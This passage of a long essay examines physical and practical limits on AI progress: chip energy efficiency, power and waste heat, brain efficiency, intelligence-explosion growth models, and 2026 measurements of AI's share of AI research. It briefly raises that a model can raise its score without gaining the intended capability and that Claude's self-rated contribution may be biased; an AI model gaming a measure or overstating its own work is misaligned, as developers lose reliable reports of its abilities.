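The lowest value of N is for a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. Real chips have far more circuitry around each multiplier. Ho and colleagues count 148,000 transistors in the H100 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. The highest value for capacitance is today's, which has hardly changed in 15 years. The lowest voltage is above the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, at which they think error correction would cancel the savings.

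If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues sampled the ranges at random and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as much work, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency and 130 times Rubin's.

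The same scaling puts the 8-bit ceiling at a quarter of the 4-bit one:

| Ceiling for 8-bit numbers | FLOP per joule | Gain over Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit with 10 erasures | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million |
| 1,000 erasures at 50 kT each | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 500 |
| Present transistor technology | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |

The estimate in the bottom row may still be optimistic, because it counts only the wires inside the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading main memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 8-bit weight takes about 40 picojoules, as much as 400 operations on Rubin. A program that uses each weight only a few times per fetch would save little energy with better arithmetic circuits.

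Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became very cheap, electricity would set the minimum price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the 16-bit ceiling, a dollar would buy 10²² FLOP, and a training run the size of Astra's would need about $100,000 of electricity. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's energy supply would power about 10³⁵ FLOP at that efficiency. The latency limit on training would cap a single three-month run far below that, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

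### More chips and more power

Forethought used energy supply to estimate how much chip production could grow. It estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow a 300,000-fold increase in chip production, or slightly more than five orders of magnitude.

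AI has already used up part of the first factor. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power consumption in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. The world generates about 3,600 gigawatts of electricity on average, so 36 gigawatts would be 1 per cent of the total, and growing from there to 20 per cent would be only a 20-fold increase.

The second factor requires a very large area of solar panels. Covering all the land on Earth with panels that convert 20 per cent of sunlight would produce roughly 1,500 times as much electricity as the world now generates. That is half of Forethought's factor, if that factor applies to electricity. Covering 1 per cent of the land, an area about the size of Mongolia, would produce 15 times as much as the world now generates. If AI used 20 per cent of that, it would have about 300 times its present power, a gain of 2.5 orders of magnitude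 rather than five.

The estimate of nine further orders of magnitude in space is based on a solid measurement, that the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But nobody has shown how to build collectors around the Sun, and a signal would take more than 16 minutes to cross a ring of them at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

For now, the supply of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which did not yet appear in the company's sales.

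This growth includes both more chips and better ones. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, 2.5-fold growth in computing power means each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's.

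### Waste heat and the planet

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that the Earth's limited ability to absorb and shed heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, rather than data or capital. They do not estimate the limit, but a short calculation gives its scale.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates about the same amount into space. Waste heat equal to 1 per cent of this would add 2.4 watts per square metre. Radiated power grows as the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would have to warm by a quarter of 1 per cent to radiate the extra heat. Its average radiating temperature is about 255 kelvins, so this is a warming of 0.6 degrees. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, would roughly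 triple that.

This would be serious, but it is a long way off. Over the whole planet, 2.4 watts per square metre adds up to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times the world's present energy use and more than 30,000 times the 36 gigawatts assumed for AI.

The effect also depends on the energy source. A nuclear power station releases about three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, and none of that heat would otherwise have reached the Earth's surface. Fossil fuels add new heat too, but the carbon dioxide they emit traps far more. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe.

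That is nearly right for solar power, but panels are darker than some of the surfaces they cover. Of every 100 units of sunlight, pale desert might absorb 65 and a panel 93. If the panel turns 20 units into electricity, it adds 28 units of heat, including the heat the computers eventually release. Over dark forest it adds about 8, and over the sea almost none. If the added heat were limited to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, nuclear power could supply about 100 times the world's present electricity, and well-placed solar panels could supply more.

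Putting computers in orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but in a vacuum they can lose it only by radiating it. NVIDIA's Rubin racks accept cooling water at 45 °C. A radiator at that temperature radiates at most 580 watts per square metre from each side, so computers drawing a gigawatt would need a panel of nearly a square kilometre.

### What the 20-watt brain shows

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought at that power is physically possible. The brain's efficiency relative to a chip depends on how much computing it does. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, five times as many as Rubin. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range it would be less efficient than Rubin, and at the top it would match the ceiling of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

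Efficiency also depends on what is measured. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring how many bits of structure a system learns per joule. If a brain's 10¹⁴ connections store 5 bits each after 30 years, it has learned at most about 25,000 bits per joule. The Landauer limit is 16 orders of magnitude higher, although most of the brain's energy goes into thinking and staying alive rather than learning.

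Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit for a machine of its size. If so, AI that matched the brain's efficiency would have little further room to improve its hardware. Cannell calculates the energy in two parts:

- **Wires.** Cannell treats a wire as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each of which needs enough energy to pass on a reliable bit, or about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of wiring that carries about 10 bits per second, which takes about 1 watt.
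- **Connections.** Cannell models each signal through a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as a multiplication with 8-bit precision. The random variation in a stream of n charged particles is about √n, so a precision of one part in 256 takes 256², or about 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000, and 10¹⁴ such multiplications per second then take between 0.1 and 0.2 watts.

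Critics on the forum LessWrong, which held a contest in 2023 to examine the argument, showed that the wire formula is not a general limit. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the estimate for present transistors, suggested testing it on a real cable. A thick coaxial cable loses about 60 per cent of a 1-gigahertz signal's power over 100 metres. A receiver can easily read a bit that arrives with 1,000 kT of energy, so the sender needs about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit, while Cannell's formula gives 10⁻⁸.

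The formula fits the wires in chips because of the voltage engineers use, not because of the Landauer limit. Charging a wire takes cV² of energy per metre, where c is the capacitance per metre and V is the voltage. At today's capacitance and 1 volt, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. At 0.1 volts it would be a hundred times less.

Other critics questioned the calculation for synapses. Each signal releases thousands of molecules and lets thousands of charged atoms into the cell, which then has to pump them out. Cannell replied that a precise analogue multiplication needs that many. But a digital multiplier with 1,000 erasures at 50 kT would use about an eighth of the energy of Cannell's analogue one, not counting the energy to fetch the numbers. The calculation also estimates the energy needed to imitate each synapse, and a different design might think equally well without imitating synapses.

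The dispute matters less for data centres than for robots, which have to carry their power supply. A machine that matched a person while using 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The world's current electricity output could run about 180 million such machines.

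## Whether the limits slow the growth of machine intelligence

AI could be far below every fundamental limit and still improve slowly, because a limit does not determine how fast AI approaches it. This distinction matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress accelerates rapidly. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965, reasoning that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at such work would design an even better machine.

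### A model of pace and ceiling

Forethought's estimate of the room for better software, 12 orders of magnitude, is about 40 doublings of effective compute. At one doubling a year, they would take 40 years. In an explosion, each doubling would speed up the next. If the first takes a year and each takes 2^(−0.3) times as long as the last, or about 0.81 times, the total is

(1 − 2⁻¹²) / (1 − 2^(−0.3)) ≈ 5.3 years.

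The first four doublings take three years, and the last 20 together take a month, so a higher ceiling would barely change how long the growth lasts. Raising it to 18 orders of magnitude would add 20 more doublings, which would take 11 hours in all.

Nobody could design, train and test a new AI system every few minutes, so a more realistic model includes a minimum doubling time. The table shows how this minimum changes the total.

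| Shortest possible doubling | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude | Years to gain 18 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| One week | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| One month | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Six months | 21 | 31 |

The minimum time per doubling affects the pace far more than the ceiling does. If each doubling takes at least six months, progress stops accelerating after four doublings and then continues at two doublings a year.

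The model also assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, analyse this condition with the equation

dI/dt = aIᵖ,

where I is a measure of capability, a is a constant, and p describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If p is greater than 1, I becomes infinite after a finite time. If p is 1 or less, it never does. The example above corresponds to p = 1.3, for which I becomes infinite after 5.3 years. Infinity is only a feature of the equation, and Jafari and colleagues add caps based on energy, memory and communication.

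A small change in p matters more than any of those caps. With p = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and 40 doublings take nearly 18,000 years. Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p from records of how a system's rate of improvement changes as its capability grows. Disagreements about an intelligence explosion are largely about p and the length of the shortest step.

### The case that the ceilings are too far away to matter

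Tom Davidson and colleagues accept that intelligence has a limit, because a computer with n bits of memory can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs, and one of them must be the most intelligent. But they see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. Humans are merely the first species on Earth able to do science, they differ widely in ability, and they still gain from larger populations and more specialisation.

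Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI would have to improve. In the first, better software is enough, and the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. The second also needs better chips, which would raise the ceiling to 18 orders of magnitude. The third needs more chip factories and power stations too. The first could start soonest because new software needs no new factories, and its ceiling is high enough that it could continue for a long time.

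The model above partly supports this argument. If p is above 1 and the steps are short, a physical limit 12 orders of magnitude away would not stop an intelligence explosion in its first few years. But the distance to the limit is not evidence that p is above 1. Forethought acknowledges that diminishing returns, regulation or other factors could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

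The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks diminishing returns are already too strong for an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". This implies that p is below 1. On this view, easy improvements run out, each new one takes more work, and developers need better AI just to maintain the pace. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the estimate.

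### Computing power for experiments

Ege Erdil, who helped derive the latency limit on training and now works at Google DeepMind, is among those who expect researchers to run short of computing power for experiments long before physics becomes an obstacle. Researchers have many ideas for better algorithms, but they have to train models to find out which ones work. An AI that produced a thousand times as many ideas would still have to test them on the same chips.

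How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power are equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the number of chips fixed, 100 times as much labour makes discovery ten times faster. Returns diminish steeply, but the pace has no maximum. A stricter model would treat experiments like the serial part of a job in Amdahl's law. If researchers spend half their time waiting for results that no amount of thought could replace, even infinitely fast thinkers could only double the pace.

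AI systems that do research use chips to think as well as to run experiments. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. A company with a fixed number of chips would eventually have to choose between more thinking and more experiments.

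The argument that experiments are a bottleneck has two main replies. First, better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so if the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves, the same chips can test twice as many models at that level. Second, a better researcher wastes fewer experiments, just as a learner who chooses questions well needs fewer answers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) concludes from its own and other studies that the bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent rapid acceleration.

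The first reply is weaker if ideas have to be tested on the largest models, because developers keep making those models larger. The training run estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra would take 104 days on 100,000 chips. A test using a thousandth of the computation would take two and a half hours on the same chips. The shortest step in the growth model could be a few days if small tests reliably predict what will work at full size, but it is closer to three months if every important improvement has to be confirmed in a full-sized run.

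Physics would allow the full-sized run to finish much sooner. Small-scale measurements suggest batches of 66 million tokens, so training on 55 trillion tokens would take about 830,000 updates. At the latency limit of 3.6 milliseconds per update, the run would take 50 minutes, but it would need at least 300 million chips. The number of chips therefore makes the run take about 3,000 times as long as it would at the latency limit, which is itself set mostly by engineering.

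### Whether learning can be shortened

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, holds that learning is computationally irreducible and bound by thermodynamics. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to carry out every step. Rivest's puzzle, with its 80 trillion successive squarings, seems irreducible to anyone who doesn't know the two secret primes. If learning were irreducible too, a more intelligent AI would need as many steps as any other learner, and each step that erased information would release heat.

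This could well be true of the exact weights that a particular training run produces, since nobody knows how to predict them without doing the training. But developers want a model with certain abilities, and many different sets of weights can provide them. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, so most of the original steps were unnecessary. Developers can also copy a trained model's weights to other machines in minutes, and the copies don't have to repeat the training.

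Thermodynamics sets only a very small minimum on the energy needed for training. At Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, a run the size of Astra's would need about 8 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household uses in a day. The real run probably took hundreds of millions of kilowatt-hours. Even the much lower ceiling for present transistors leaves room for a hundredfold improvement in energy efficiency. Chips are still far from the Landauer limit, but energy may well slow AI down because power stations take years to build.

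### Unpredictability and slow experiments

The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will soon run out of existing knowledge to learn from and will then have to get new knowledge from real-world tests, which are slow. Simulations cannot replace these tests because a simulation is only as good as the assumptions people put into it. Go and chess are exceptions because the simulated game is the real game. An AI could run many experiments in parallel, but each would still take as long as the events it measured.

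Some of these waiting times are very long. The table gives typical figures for several kinds of test.

| Step | Time it takes now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a training method at a thousandth of full size | hours | Number of chips |
| Training a full-sized model | about three months | Number of chips |
| Making a batch of advanced chips | about three months | Hundreds of manufacturing steps in sequence |
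| Building a chip factory | two years or more | Construction and equipment |
| Finding out whether a drug improves five-year survival | more than five years | The patients have to be followed for five years |

Greater intelligence could shorten some of these steps more than others. A better manufacturing process might make chips in weeks, but nobody can observe five-year survival in less than five years. A medical AI that needed results sooner would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether tumours shrink, and these can mislead.

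The essay also argues that the world is too unpredictable for intelligence to be of unlimited use. It claims that an AI a thousand times more intelligent than people could not forecast the weather much further ahead, and that its plans would lose value in the same way. The general point is sound for chaotic systems, although the essay's figure of three days for weather forecasts is too low. However, unpredictability limits what an AI can do with its intelligence and does not obviously slow that intelligence's growth. Researchers don't have to predict a year ahead which training method will work, because they can test it. In a contest, an AI also needs only to plan better than its opponents, who face the same uncertainty.

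The essay concludes that AI will probably level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who has memorised all human knowledge. One commenter agreed that AI would level off, but expected it to do so far above human level. Evidence from mathematics already counts against the lower estimate. According to Patel, an AI system solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. But mathematics is a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world.

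Slow experiments would therefore delay some kinds of progress much more than others. Epoch AI separates two claims that people often combine. The first, which it considers quite plausible, is that AI could automate AI research and then improve very quickly. The second is that within a year or two, such an AI would develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Hardly anyone has estimated how much work and testing these technologies would need, even with a very capable AI. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology at a time, stating what the AI can do, and working out how long the project would take.

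### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

AI companies now publish some evidence on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. It states that AI has not reached this stage.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement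 to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. No task reached full autonomy, but Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work.

Claude's share of the work does not measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, if people spend more time checking its output. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude also rated its own contribution, so the 26 per cent figure may be biased.

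The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

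The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

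METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders cannot properly check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Globaia, METR also found that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

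Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, calculated how much faster the researchers must have become. Effective compute grows through better software and more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the growth, software must improve three times as fast to double the pace, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.

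Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits this calculation, but such reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

Cotra's result gives some support to both sides of the debate about experiments. The pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so a shortage of chips has not prevented acceleration so far. But on Cotra's assumptions, a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubled the pace, and a second doubling would need a much larger increase.

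One doubling of the pace also does not prove that a self-sustaining loop has begun. Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time of the first reasoning models. AI did little AI research then, so the change looks more like a single jump caused by a new method. In the growth model with p = 1.3, the pace doubles with every 3.3 doublings of effective compute. A second doubling, also caused by AI, would be much harder to explain as a one-off event.

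Google DeepMind also credits AI with part of its recent progress and its faster launches. In November 2026 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to describe AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker meaning than Anthropic's.

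More frequent launches do not show that capabilities are improving faster, because each new model may be a smaller improvement. AI's help may also only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as Naam suggests.

### Forecasts for the next few years

Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but in November 2026 began to expect AI that matches the best human AI researchers within about two years. One reason was that AI had become very good at well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. Patel argues that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work.

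Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, because a model can raise its score without becoming more capable in the way its developers intended. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist, including a model's loss on unseen text and how quickly it masters a new video game. As discussed earlier, however, a large gain in reasoning may barely change the average loss. Learning an unfamiliar game is a better test, but it takes longer and covers only some abilities.

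Two forecasters debated the same question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 per cent. They disagreed mainly about a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps improving on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo expects that fully automating AI research will remove present weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the feedback from AI improving AI would continue for many orders of magnitude.

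Even so, their views have moved closer. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. The obstacles both sides discuss are chips, data and the difficulty of finding new ideas. Neither side's forecast depends on the Landauer limit, the speed of light or any other fundamental limit.

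### Why exponential growth has to end

Physical growth could also be fast for a while. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build and whose output could double within weeks. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much power as the world now uses, a gap of about 44 doublings. An economy that started at today's power use and doubled it every four weeks would need the Sun's entire output in less than four years. Transport, construction and heat would slow growth well before then, and no steady rate of doubling could continue for long within the solar system.

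Further growth would need other stars, and the speed of light limits how soon anyone can reach them. The volume within reach after time t grows only as t³, and so do the resources in it if matter and energy are spread evenly. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Suppose a civilisation already uses all the Sun's power and doubles its use every year. After 37 years it would need 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, stars like the Sun, comparable to the number in the Milky Way. But fewer than a thousand stars lie within 37 light-years.

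Slower growth only delays the problem. At 2 per cent a year, power use doubles every 35 years, so the same 37 doublings would take about 1,300 years. In that time light could reach at most a few tens of millions of stars.

Growth in proportion to t³ slows down, because each doubling takes 26 per cent of the time that has already passed since the expansion began. After 1,000 years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. More efficient computers could make up for this only for a time, because the Bekenstein bound limits their memory.

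Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that humanity could, within decades, be able to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy it can reach. The number of these galaxies is finite. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a probe launched today could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light-years away.
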